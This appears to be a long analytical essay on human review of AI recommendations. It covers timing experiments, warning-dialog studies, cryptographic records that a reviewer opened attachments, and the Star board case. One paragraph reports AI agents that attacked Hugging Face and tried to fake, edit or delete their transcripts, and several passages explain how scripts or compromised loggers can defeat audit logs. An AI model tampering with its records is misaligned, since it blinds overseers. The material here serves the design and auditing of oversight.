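Rastogi and colleagues studied how the time people spend with a recommendation in view affects anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In their first experiment, 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a course from ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and the parents' education. They practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate, then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on display. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student, depending on the block of questions, and could not move on until the time had run out.

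For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted line rises by 15 points between 10 and 25 seconds, but because the sample was small, the confidence interval runs from about 1.5 points to 27.

The allotted time was a maximum as well as a minimum, so participants in the 10-second block had to answer within 10 seconds, which a pilot test had suggested was about the least the task required. The experiment therefore compares hurried people with less hurried ones. It is good evidence that haste leads people to accept wrong advice, but weaker evidence that someone ready to approve after 10 seconds would do better if the software made them wait another 15. When asked how often they used all the time available, 15 participants said frequently,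 24 occasionally, and 8 rarely or never.

More time did not help with every error, either. The AI was right about 21 of the 36 students (58.3%), so it must have been wrong about seven students in addition to the eight whose predictions the researchers had reversed. Yet participants disagreed with only about one in ten of the unreversed predictions, whether they had 10 seconds or 25. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing no more than the AI did about those students. Waiting will not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see a mistake, unless it gives them a chance to ask somebody who has that knowledge.

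The second experiment, with 479 participants, is closer to a practical policy. The AI now had only seven facts about each student while participants had ten, so they had something to add. One group had 17.5 seconds for every student. A second had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, which took the same time in total. Another group followed the same schedule but could also see whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI had low confidence and was wrong, the group with 17.5 seconds was right 36.4% of the time and the group with 25 seconds 37.5%, so the extra 7.5 seconds alone made almost no difference. Accuracy rose to 43.8% in the group that also saw the confidence level.

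No group received the label without the extra time, so the label alone may have caused the entire effect. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who had no AI.

On cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, participants who had 25 seconds per student and had not seen the AI's answer were right 61.8% of the time. Participants who had the same 25 seconds but saw the AI's wrong answer did 24 points worse. Additional time has a much smaller effect than this, which suggests that the order in which reviewers see information matters more than how long they have.

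As a side effect, participants whose time varied with the AI's confidence, but who did not know why, agreed with its high-confidence predictions less often than the others did (84% against about 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that getting extra time only for low-confidence predictions made these participants underrate the AI. An organisation that sets a longer *W* for riskier cases would face a similar problem, since reviewers can infer the risk from the length of the window.

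Among experiments with AI advice, these come closest to testing a deliberation window, but their longest wait was 25 seconds. Nobody appears to have published a test of an enforced wait of hours or days between an AI system's recommendation and a professional's approval.

### Disabled buttons and repetition

Computer security offers a closer match for the short screen timer. Warning dialogs have trained people to click "OK" without reading, and *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) studied ways to stop this. The researchers sent Mechanical Turk workers to review online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which asked participants to install a plug-in. The plug-in's publisher appeared as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros for the o's, for others.

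In the ordinary dialog, 61% of participants installed the suspicious plug-in and 63% the genuine one, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. Another version disabled the "install" option for five seconds and, when the participant's mouse reached that option, moved a yellow highlight across to the publisher's name. With this version, only 31% installed the suspicious plug-in, while 60% still installed the genuine one. Participants were better at telling the two apart and hardly more reluctant to install plug-ins in general.

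Part of the reduction came from the highlight, which brought suspicious installations down to 43% without the five-second block. The delay seems to account for the remaining 11 points or so, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so that difference could be due to chance.

The same experiment gives rare evidence on whether people act on the errors they find. Afterwards, participants had to pick the publisher's name from a list of five. Of the 30 people who installed the suspicious plug-in despite the delay, 16 correctly picked the misspelt name. A few may have guessed, but others had evidently seen the problem and installed the plug-in anyway. In earlier trials, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A reviewer who notices something odd in a file can likewise feel safe approving it if an appeal process or a second signature comes later.

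A second experiment compared 5-second and 10-second delays on a dialog asking for access to the user's files. The longer delay reduced the share of people who granted an alarming request from 27% to 19%, and the share who granted a harmless one from 36% to 24%. The groups had only 34 to 37 members each, so these figures are rough, but the longer delay seems to have made people less likely to grant either request without helping them tell the two apart. Participants could always refuse immediately, as reviewers can when a gate delays only approval.

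Reviewers see the same screen hundreds of times, and people stop noticing what they see often. To imitate this, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a third experiment in which participants repeatedly dismissed one dialog, as fast as they liked, that contained an unimportant line of text. The line was then replaced with an instruction to choose the other button. With the ordinary dialog, 14% of participants noticed at once, compared with 59% with the highlight and delay and 73% when they had to retype the line before continuing.

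All those participants had become habituated, so the experiment could not show how much repetition had reduced their response to the change. The following year Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated it with an added group who saw the dialog only a few times before the change. Heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change in the ordinary dialog to a third. Designs that delayed people still did better than the ordinary dialog, but some of them also lost part of their effect with repetition. Only the two designs that forced people to do something with the text itself, such as retyping it, kept their effect.

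This is somewhat encouraging for timed gates, because it shows that a pause can stay effective through many repetitions, at least within a session of a few minutes. But these dialogs highlighted the one line that mattered. In an 80-page case file, nobody knows in advance where the mistake is, and if the software could point to it, the organisation would hardly need the reviewer. Retyping has the same limitation.

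Longer timers also risk losing the reviewer's attention. Tan and colleagues collect rules of thumb from earlier research on computer response times, which suggest that people's attention drifts after about 10 seconds and that they become likely to switch to something else at around 15. A reviewer facing a 60-second timer may well switch to another tab until it ends. In one of the studies they cite, adding half a second to every action in a data-exploration tool made people look at less of the data and notice less in it. A gate should therefore delay the approve button but keep the documents as quick to open as possible.

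### Pressure and practice

Almost none of the participants in these studies were busy. Wen Yin, one of the researchers behind the 2026 experiment on response times, told Washington Square News that its participants faced no time pressure. *Algorithm Reliance*, an experiment on people who serve customers with the help of an algorithm, suggests what happens when people are busy. Participants with a heavy load and a superior algorithm worked faster than the others, particularly in later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice.

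The algorithm was good, and following it improved both the decisions and the speed. But the same habit is dangerous when the algorithm is wrong. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece by a social psychologist, draws on his own research into people who worked with AI systems that supply direct answers. They came to rely on the system more over time, and when it later gave incorrect guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola did not test whether a delay would help. A reviewer in the second year of the job has had far more time to acquire this habit than anyone in a half-hour experiment, so results from new participants probably overstate how much waiting helps.

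### From seconds to days

A window of several days, unlike a timer, lets the reviewer order a missing medical record or get outside advice. The experiments above provide no evidence for or against this benefit.

The nearest thing to field evidence comes from mortgages. In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ran a pilot with several lenders in which borrowers completed their loans electronically and could see the documents before the closing meeting. The bureau reported in 2015 that these borrowers scored higher than those who closed on paper in surveys about how well they understood the loan, how efficient the process was and how much control they felt.

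The pilot cannot show that the extra days caused this. Borrowers who received documents early usually also received them electronically, with explanations on screen, and the Bureau did not randomly assign borrowers to either method. Lenders who volunteer for such a trial may also treat their customers better anyway. Feeling in control does not mean that a borrower would find a mistake in the loan terms and refuse to sign, and the pilot did not test this by planting mistakes. The borrowers were also reading about their own debts, unlike a salaried reviewer.

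The drawbacks are better documented than the benefits, at least for short waits. When the advice was wrong, people in the carbohydrate experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex than those that gave advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist forcing designs and suggest reserving them for the small share of cases where these designs are likely to change the outcome.

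Some reviewers benefit more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both halves improved by similar amounts on the easier task of spotting the right ingredient to remove. Participants who enjoyed thinking more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others did not favor either. A manager who removes a timer because reviewers complain could therefore take it away from those who benefit most.

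Reasonable evidence supports a pause of a few seconds with a pointer to the critical fact, for decisions that a person makes rarely. The evidence for a bare timer on a long queue of files is poor, and there is almost none for a window of days, apart from the sensible argument that people cannot consider what they have had no time to read. An organisation could test the longer window on its own cases by assigning different lengths at random and later carefully auditing how many wrong recommendations reviewers had approved under each. The test would need far more than 500 cases, because if one recommendation in fifty is wrong, 500 cases contain only about ten errors, too few to tell a two-day window from a two-hour one.

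## What a hash of an opened attachment proves

An approver can wait out the deliberation window without opening the case file, so an approval gate can also require proof of information access. The record behind that proof combines hash functions, digital signatures, hash chains and trusted timestamps, all of which are standard cryptographic tools.

### The four tools

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a digest of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated result. The same file always has the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a matching digest is strong evidence that the file is the same.

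The digest depends only on the file's bytes, so saving a PDF again can change it even if every word stays the same. Two systems may also log the same event with the fields in a different order, which changes the digest. The organisation therefore has to set one exact format for each record before hashing it, which engineers call canonicalisation.

To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from that private key and that exact message. An HMAC is simpler and uses one secret key both to compute a code for a message and to check it, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one.

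In a hash chain, each log record includes the digest of the record before it. If somebody edits record 5, its digest no longer matches the copy in record 6. To hide the edit, they must recompute every later record, which takes a computer moments. The chain therefore exposes the edit only if someone else has kept a later digest.

The usual protocol for trusted timestamps is RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001. The organisation sends a hash of the file to an outside authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the file. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a paper on what the records of AI agents can establish, describes such a timestamp as evidence that the data existed before a particular time. The timestamp does not show how long the data had existed by then.

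### The record step by step

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a claim, and the refusal needs approval from a reviewer named Okafor. The case file has three attachments, and the minimum deliberation window is 24 hours.

When the file is ready, the server computes the digest of each attachment and logs the list of digests, called a manifest, with the time of delivery. Whenever Okafor opens an attachment, the server logs the account, the time and the digest. It should compute this digest from the bytes it sends. If it copied the digest from the manifest, the log would look correct even when the server had sent an old version.

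To approve, Okafor signs a single message that contains the proposed action, the digests of the three attachments and the digest of the latest log record. The gate checks the signature and compares the signed digests with the current manifest. It then applies two conditions. Let *R* be the set of digests the reviewer must open and *O* the set that the reviewer's account opened between delivery *d* and approval *t*. The approval is valid only if

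*R* ⊆ *O* and *t* − *d* ≥ *W*.

The log below is fictional and shortens each digest to four characters. The claims department replaces one attachment, the specialist's letter, after Okafor has opened it.

| No. | Time | Event | File digests | Digest of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 10:00 | Server delivers claim form, scan report and specialist's letter | 7c1e, 94d0, 3fa8 | none |
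| 2 | Mon 14:10 | Okafor's account opens claim form | 7c1e | e05b |
| 3 | Mon 14:12 | Okafor's account opens scan report | 94d0 | 18c7 |
| 4 | Mon 14:19 | Okafor's account opens specialist's letter | 3fa8 | c92f |
| 5 | Tue 09:30 | Claims department replaces specialist's letter | b62d replaces 3fa8 | 6ad4 |
| 6 | Tue 10:05 | Okafor signs approval; gate rejects it | 7c1e, 94d0, 3fa8 | f310 |
| 7 | Tue 10:08 | Okafor's account opens new letter | b62d | 2b8e |
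| 8 | Wed 09:40 | Okafor signs approval; gate accepts it | 7c1e, 94d0, b62d | d471 |

By 10:05 on Tuesday, more than 24 hours had passed since delivery, and Okafor had opened a document called "specialist's letter". If the gate had checked only file names, it would have accepted the approval. The digests show that the letter in the file by then was a different version, b62d, which Okafor had not opened. This insurer treats a replaced letter as a material change, so the window also restarted at 09:30 on Tuesday, and the gate could not accept an approval before 09:30 on Wednesday.

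The signature in record 8 covers the digest of record 7, which depends on all the earlier records. The insurer therefore cannot change any of the first seven records and keep the approval valid unless it has Okafor's private key. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft standard for human approval of AI agents' actions, similarly has the approver sign a message that includes the digest of the log's most recent receipt.

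This protection depends on who holds the key. Schrock recommends a key that stays inside the approver's device and works only after a fingerprint or PIN check. In some older systems, the operator logs the approver in and then signs on their behalf. Schrock would label those signatures as the operator's assertion, because the operator could fabricate an approval.

### Hashing a file without opening it

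Anyone who holds a file can compute its digest without looking at the contents, and a laptop can do this in well under a second for a 20-megabyte scan report. The reviewer doesn't need the file, since the digests are already in the manifest and software can copy them into the approval. A signed list of digests therefore establishes which file versions the approval refers to, but not that anyone opened them. The only evidence of that comes from the server or viewer that wrote records 2, 3, 4 and 7.

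The server can record only that someone using Okafor's account requested a file and that the server sent it. A "download all" button or a browser that fetches files in advance produces the same request. If a gate had checked only for requests, a script could have fetched the patient files for Cigna's batch denials in the background, and the log would have shown them as opened.

A viewer program can record more, such as which page was open and for how long. But the page may have been behind another window, or the reviewer may have been away from the computer.

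### Stronger evidence of opening

To stop people from copying digests, the server can send a new random number and ask for the digest of that number joined to the file. The answer is not in any log, so a correct one shows that some computer in contact with the server had the file at that moment, though the computer can produce the answer without displaying a page.

Another design delivers the attachments encrypted and releases each decryption key only when the reviewer asks for it. If the server never released the key to the scan report, Okafor cannot have read that copy. A log with no key request is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer did not open a file, provided no unencrypted copy was in circulation, and the gate can reject an approval on that basis. A logged request is only slightly better evidence that the reviewer did open the file, since a script can request keys too. A custodian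 outside the organisation could hold the keys, and its log would give an auditor a second record of every request.

The server can also print a one-time code inside the document, say on page 43 of the scan report, and require the reviewer to enter it. A correct code shows that a person or a program extracted text from that page. However, the reviewer can search for the code or get it from a colleague, and may look for it instead of reading the report. A random code also contains no information about the decision, unlike the line that people had to retype in the warning-dialog experiments.

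Adding the code to the file also complicates the hashing, because each reviewer's copy then has its own digest. The log has to record the digests of both the original and the marked copy, unless the viewer displays the code over the page and leaves the file unchanged.

None of these designs deals with a screen that shows the wrong information. An approver might see a payment to one account while signing a payment to another. Schrock calls this a presentation attack and considers it the most serious risk in the protocol. The signing program must therefore build what it displays from the same bytes it hashes, never from a separate description. For the largest transactions, a second device that the operator doesn't control must also show the amount and the recipient.

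Schrock also lets the approver's signature cover a digest of the text the program was supposed to display, so a verifier can detect a mismatch between that text and the action. The draft states that even a match does not prove that the text appeared on the physical screen or that the person understood it.

### What the record can support

Brömme proposes stating what each piece of evidence supports and what assumptions that support depends on. Applying this to Okafor's second approval gives four claims.

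| Claim | Evidence | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Version: the approval refers to letter b62d | Digest in the signed message | The insurer kept the letter, so an auditor can hash it again |
| Integrity: nobody changed record 4 afterwards | Hash chain and signature | Okafor alone controls the key, or an outsider holds a later digest |
| Order: Okafor's account opened the letter before the approval | Position in the chain | The server logged events as they happened |
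| Time: the approval came at least 24 hours after the change | Times in the log | The server's clock was right and nobody invented the times |

The record identifies an account and a key, but an auditor may not be able to tell from it who was at the screen. A fingerprint check ties the signature to a person present at the time of signing, but an assistant could have opened the three attachments the day before while Okafor was still logged in. The record also doesn't show whether anyone read or understood the pages, so any conclusion about the quality of the review needs a separate argument.

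The record also doesn't show whether the case file was complete. If the insurer left a favourable medical opinion off the manifest, Okafor could open every listed file and pass the gate without learning that the opinion existed. Trans Union's directors could likewise have read every paper they were given and still missed the finance department's study.

The log can also have gaps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, meaning that the log contains an entry for everything that happened. A hash chain protects only integrity, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no broken link.

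Brömme measures a log's completeness as *C* = *M* / *N*, where *N* is the number of events that should be in the log and *M* is the number of those that have a valid record. Under a rule that each current attachment must be opened, *C* was 2/3 when Okafor first tried to approve. *N* must come from a source other than the log. If auditors took it from the log, they would not count missing events, and *C* would always be 1.

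A record can make tampering detectable and still be incomplete. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes one of the few systems with measurements. The software records what an AI agent does and protects the record with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an append-only log. In tests, it detected all three kinds of tampering tried, but its records contained only about 65% of what they should have over ten test scenarios, because it does not yet capture some types of event.

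Zhao uses a fictional firm to show what this means for an auditor. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. Its written policy covers emails with attachments, and requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment's digest before the email is sent. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway keep separate logs, and the gateway computes the digest of each attachment as it leaves.

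For one email, all three logs agree. The permission server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later with the same digest. For a second email, the digests in the agent's and the gateway's logs also match, but the only sign of approval is a click in the agent's own chat window. The permission server has no record of it. If the server's log is complete for the period, this email refutes the firm's claim. A third email has no surviving permission record because the firm lost an hour of logs, so Zhao counts it as undecidable.

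An insurer might claim that its reviewers opened every required attachment before every refusal in March. One refusal without a matching opening would refute the claim, as long as the log of openings was complete. To support the claim, the insurer would need evidence that the log covered every refusal, ideally from a record someone else keeps. If an outside contractor mails the refusal letters, an auditor could compare the contractor's list of letters with the log.

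### Whose log it is

In a dispute over whether reviewers looked at their files, the organisation under suspicion usually runs the server, sets the clock and writes the log. Earlier wording of Schrock's draft describes such logs as the product of "the party whose conduct is under examination". The log may be accurate, but an outsider has little means of checking it. The three Cigna plaintiffs who could not sue over PxDx had this problem, because they had no evidence to rebut the company's account of its own letters.

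Outside anchoring reduces this dependence. Every evening, the insurer could send the latest digest of its log to a timestamp authority, a public log or a regulator. If it later edited Monday's records, the digest recomputed from them would no longer match the one it sent that evening. On Monday the insurer also doesn't know which of the day's refusals will end in court, so it has little reason to falsify any particular record before the dispute begins, and it can't do so unnoticed afterwards.

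To anchor many records cheaply, a computer hashes their digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single digest remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final digest is its root. An insurer with 10,000 records a day can publish one root and later prove that a given record was among them by supplying about 14 other digests. With daily anchoring, the insurer can still rewrite the day's records until it publishes the root that evening. Brömme notes that anchoring each record immediately gives more precise times, but costs more and reveals more about the organisation's activity.

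Anchoring does not make a record true, since the insurer will anchor whatever the server logs, including openings that never happened. Brömme (2026) warns in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, an earlier paper on the same architecture, that a compromised logging system could suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute. A dishonest log keeper could also show different histories to different people, which outsiders can detect only by comparing the digests they received. Schrock requires these outside witnesses to be under separate control, because several programs run by one operator offer no independent check.

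When a reviewer approves an AI agent's actions, the agent might tamper with the log. Brömme's earlier paper cites the 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal security evaluations. Investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend solely on records the agents can influence.

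### Proving the wait

An outside timestamp shows only that something existed no later than a certain time, so it is of limited help in proving a deliberation window. To prove a 24-hour wait from Monday at 10:00, the insurer has to show that the case file was delivered by then and that Okafor signed no earlier than Tuesday at 10:00. A timestamp on the case file helps with the first part, though it shows only that the file existed, not that Okafor had it. A timestamp on the approval does not help with the second, because Okafor could sign at 10:01 on Monday and the insurer could hold the signed approval and have it stamped on Tuesday.

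The signed message therefore has to include something that nobody could have known before the window ended. An outside party could issue a random number at that point, and any signature that includes the number must have been made afterwards. Schrock's draft already has a suitable field. Each message in its newest format must include a fresh random value, to stop anyone from combining signatures from separate attempts. The value must come from the party relying on the approval, or from a component that party trusts, and the software that organises the approvals must not choose it. If an independent issuer withheld the value until the window ended, its presence in the message would also prove that the approver signed after the window.

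Computation can replace the outside party. In *Proof of Process*, Condrey (2026) proposes a way for writers to document how they produced a text. It uses verifiable delay functions, calculations whose results are quick to check but whose steps must run one after another, so adding computers does not speed them up. The writer's software repeatedly hashes the document, runs a delay and links the result to the next version. According to Condrey, the whole chain takes at least as long as the sum of the delays.

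A gate could start such a calculation from the digest of the manifest and require the answer in the approval. This would set a minimum time between the manifest and the approval without relying on anyone's clock, although a faster processor would shorten it somewhat. But the computer can run the calculation while Okafor is away. The draft also concerns writing, and typing produces much more evidence than reading does. Even for writing, Condrey claims only that a typing pattern can be "consistent with human input" and excludes any claim about whether a human or an AI did the thinking.

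Condrey's later version, *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* (2026), treats the person producing the evidence as the main adversary, whereas most earlier uses of this kind of technology guarded against outside threats such as malware. The problem is harder for a reviewer gate, because the reviewer may want to skip the file while the organisation wants a quick signature, and between them they control both the viewer and the server.

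### Proposals, products and tests

Schrock's draft is the closest published design to the signing step described above. Schrock, who works at the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and in August 2026 the organisation listed this one as an individual submission with no route to publication yet. The draft's running example is a $2.4 million bank transfer that needs two approvals.

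The draft lacks both controls. Its example message expires after 15 minutes but has no earliest signing time and no field for the attachments an approver opened. An organisation could add the attachment digests to the description of the action, so that the signature covers them. If it also required a one-day wait, it would have to issue the message near the end of that wait, because a message issued at the start would expire long before the gate could accept it.

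The protection a receipt gives depends on where the check takes place. In the strongest arrangement Schrock describes, the system that carries out the action, such as the bank's payment system, verifies the approval itself. A separate layer in front of that system gives less protection, because an operator who controls the code can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, actions go ahead regardless and the receipts are used only for audit.

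Considerable technical testing has checked whether programs handle the protocol's approvals correctly. Formal models show, under stated assumptions, that nobody can approve their own request or use an approval twice. A separately written verification program passed all 164 test cases in July 2026, though the set of tests has since grown. Schrock acknowledges that the reference software still lacks some required features. The draft expressly states that a receipt does not establish that the approver understood the request.

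Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* documents a software feature that asks a human operator to approve certain actions by AI agents. The operator sees a card with the proposed action, the agent's stated reason, the likely impact, instructions for undoing it and an expiry time. The software hashes the whole card, and a decision counts only if it returns the same hash. If the card has changed or expired, the software refuses the decision and logs the refusal.

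This is a record of the card that the software issued, though the documentation presents it as proof of what the approver was told. Whether the operator saw the card depends on the chat program that displayed it. Nobody will type a 64-character digest by hand, so returning it presumably takes one click. The documentation describes a deadline for decisions but no minimum waiting time, log of opened files, or test results.

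Bernstein also protects its log with an HMAC. That lets the organisation check its own history, but an outside auditor would need the same secret key, and anyone with the key can rebuild the chain with different contents. Schrock rules out HMACs for evidence that outsiders have to verify and uses signatures instead.

The remaining work is at an earlier stage. Both of Brömme's papers are conceptual and report no evaluation, and Zhao constructed the email case for teaching without running an agent. The companion protocol in Condrey's *Proof of Process (PoP)* (2026) was last revised in February 2026 and has expired. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls NovaFabric experimental, and no independent party has yet tried to verify its records. Whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

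Nobody appears to have published a trial of human reviewers using a gate that checks opened attachments. An organisation can still test the software before relying on it by replacing a file after a reviewer has opened it, resubmitting an old approval, and running a script that requests every attachment without displaying any. A well-built gate should stop the first two, but the script will probably get through.

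## From activity records to real review: the argument and its weak points

Suppose the gate works exactly as intended. The clock is right, the log is complete and nobody runs a script. For the refusal that Okafor approved, the log shows that more than a day passed and that Okafor's account opened all three attachments. The insurer now wants to tell the claimant, or a court, that a person reviewed the claim. Its argument has four steps:

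1. The window passed and the reviewer's account opened the files.
2. So the reviewer could have examined the case.
3. So the reviewer did examine it.
4. So the approval was an exercise of judgment.

The log is evidence only for the first claim in the argument. Each later inference depends on an assumption about the reviewer, the file or the job, and these assumptions fail in ordinary ways.

### Hard cases

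Okafor opens the scan report at 12:05, goes to lunch and comes back at one o'clock. Okafor could have examined the case in that time but didn't. The log still shows 55 minutes on the report, as it would for someone who had studied it throughout.

The log can also make a good review look bad. A specialist who has handled thousands of similar claims opens the claim form, sees that the bill is for the left knee and the referral for the right, and knows within a minute that the claim needs correcting. That was a real review, because the specialist would have noticed if the two had matched. The gate still rejects the signature because the specialist hasn't opened the other two attachments. With no intent to deceive, the specialist opens each for a second and signs. After a few months, the log shows one-second openings from the best reviewers as well as the worst, so auditors can no longer use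 them to tell the two apart.

A third reviewer reads every page and finds a mistake, but the department head has to agree to every override and never does. The log is complete, yet the approval reflects the department head's judgment, not the reviewer's. Commenting on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026) on a European Commission forum, Cristina Chiorsac writes that recording an approval is fairly easy, but showing that the person had enough context, understanding, authority and opportunity to exercise judgment is much harder. Another participant, Royce Priem, points out that nobody can establish later whether the reviewer could still intervene unless the system recorded it at the time. A gate could record part of this by logging whether the "reject" option was working and whether anyone could still reverse the action, but it could not record what happens to people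 who choose "reject".

Finally, a reviewer may open every document and still trust the software's one-page summary over the evidence, which is automation bias. Suppose the summary states that a scan shows no injury, but page 12 of the scan report describes one. The reviewer reads the summary, skims the report for confirmation, misses the injury and signs. The log still shows that the reviewer opened page 12.

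### The Star board papers

A board can also depend on summaries because nobody has given it anything else. Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued eleven directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment Group, alleging that they had paid too little attention to money laundering and criminal infiltration. The accounting firm KPMG had reviewed Star's anti-money-laundering programme and found several serious problems. According to Actuarial Eye's *Book review The Star Judgment* (2026), an actuary's account of reading the whole ruling, the board's audit committee received KPMG's executive summary and a second summary from management, which stated that all the problems were being fixed. It did not receive the full report or hear from KPMG directly. A log of opened documents could still have shown that every committee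 member had opened everything they received.

On other matters, the directors had too much to read. *When Management Fails the Board*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Ashurst, reports that board packs ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before the meeting. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts the directors' argument that nobody could reasonably expect them to review so much. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court rejected this argument in his liability judgment of March 2026. He held that a board controls what it receives, so it cannot plead that it was unable to cope with the volume. Better Boards' *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) quotes his requirement that information reach directors "in a form that is both comprehensive and capable of proper digestion".

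Lee also criticised how executives prepare such papers. In Ashurst's reading of the judgment, executives should resist putting everything into the pack to protect themselves from criticism, and must present critical information so that the board notices its importance. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* adds that mere references buried in appendices were not sufficient disclosure.

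The last point bears most directly on proof of information access, because readers who are given everything at once may not find the page that matters. An access log would list the appendix as delivered and opened, and management could cite the entry as proof that the board knew. But the executives at Star had not adequately informed the board, because they put the reference where directors were unlikely to notice it.

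Despite these remarks, the court dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that only the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer were found to have breached their duties. The directors were entitled to rely on management to bring them the important risks, and management had not done so. ASIC also failed to prove the particular case it had pleaded. In June, Lee (2026) wrote in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* that the dismissal did not endorse the quality of the board's governance, and that the evidence had not generally shown vigilant directors with enquiring minds.

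*What can be done about expanding board packs and information overload?*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, describes an earlier example, a May 2007 board pack at the property group Centro. It reportedly ran to 1,180 pages, two of which were central to the later court case. A director reading at two minutes a page would have needed about 39 hours. Flicking through at two seconds a page would take about 39 minutes and still leave a record of every page being opened.

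Few people read such a pack from beginning to end. Shackell and Williams (2026), in *When risk gets lost in the noise*, describe directors reading what seems central, scanning what seems material, and trusting that somebody would have clearly flagged anything alarming. This is a sensible way to cope, but it makes directors depend on whoever wrote the headings.

An approval gate could make this worse. Each document the insurer adds to Okafor's manifest makes Okafor a little less likely to notice the important one, while making the insurer's record of how much Okafor consulted look more impressive. If the refusal later proves wrong, the insurer can point to the opened file and blame Okafor. The rule that overload is no excuse would be harsh here, because a claims reviewer, unlike a board, usually can't order shorter papers. The organisation should therefore require reviewers to open only the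 few documents that could change the decision, and make the rest available without recording whether anyone opens them.

A deliberation window would have given Star's directors more time with their papers. If the window had run from delivery of the complete pack, the board could not have made a valid decision at a meeting on papers that had arrived minutes earlier. The board also approved two written resolutions within 24 hours, without meeting, to raise the credit limits of the casino's biggest junket operators (businesses that bring in wealthy gamblers and often lend them money). A window would have slowed those approvals, and both operators later turned out to be unsuitable. But two extra days would not have supplied the information management had left out unless a director had used the time to ask for it.

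Readers with too much to get through increasingly turn to AI. According to Ashurst, Lee thought many directors were almost certainly already using it informally to prepare for meetings. He saw real potential in this, but Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) reports his view that AI-generated summaries cannot replace careful reading, and that papers must be digestible without them. This is a problem for access logs, because the entry is the same whether a reviewer opens a file to read it or to paste it into a chatbot.

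### What a pass and a failure are worth

The insurer cannot be sure from the log whether a review was real, so it has to treat the log as evidence with a certain strength. In an invented example, reviewers really examined 500 of 1,000 approved cases and were careless with the other 500. A check on time spent and files opened passes 95% of the real reviews. The other 5% fail for innocent reasons, such as a specialist needing only one document. Before anyone has learned how the check works, it also passes 10% of the careless reviews, because the reviewer happened to leave a file open long enough.

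The check then passes 475 real reviews and 50 careless ones, so the probability that a passing review is real is 475/525, or about 90%. That would be good evidence in most settings.

Reviewers soon learn what the check measures. Suppose they care no more about the cases than before, but 80% of careless reviews now pass it.

| Out of 1,000 approvals | Before reviewers learn the check | After |
|---|---|---|
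| Real reviews that pass | 475 | 475 |
| Careless reviews that pass | 50 | 400 |
| Chance that a pass was a real review | 90% | 54% |
| Real reviews that fail | 25 | 25 |
| Careless reviews that fail | 450 | 100 |
| Chance that a failure was careless | 95% | 80% |

The probability that a pass reflects a real review is now 54%, barely above the 50% the insurer could have assumed without any check. The overall pass rate has risen from 52.5% to 87.5%. A manager who watched only that figure would conclude that reviewing had greatly improved, although the number of real reviews has not changed.

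Once reviewers have adapted, a failed check loses less of its value as evidence than a passed one, and four out of five failures are still careless reviews. This is because careless reviewers can open a file without reading it, but anyone who reads a file has to open it. If every real review passed, a failure would prove carelessness, no matter how many careless reviews also passed.

The same point can be put in terms of odds. Let *r* be the share of real reviews that pass and *c* the share of careless reviews that pass. A pass multiplies the odds that the review was real by *r*/*c*, and a failure multiplies the odds that it was careless by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *r*). With the original figures, these factors are 9.5 and 18. After reviewers adapt, they fall to about 1.2 and 4. With *r* at 95%, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass for any *c* between 5% and 95%.

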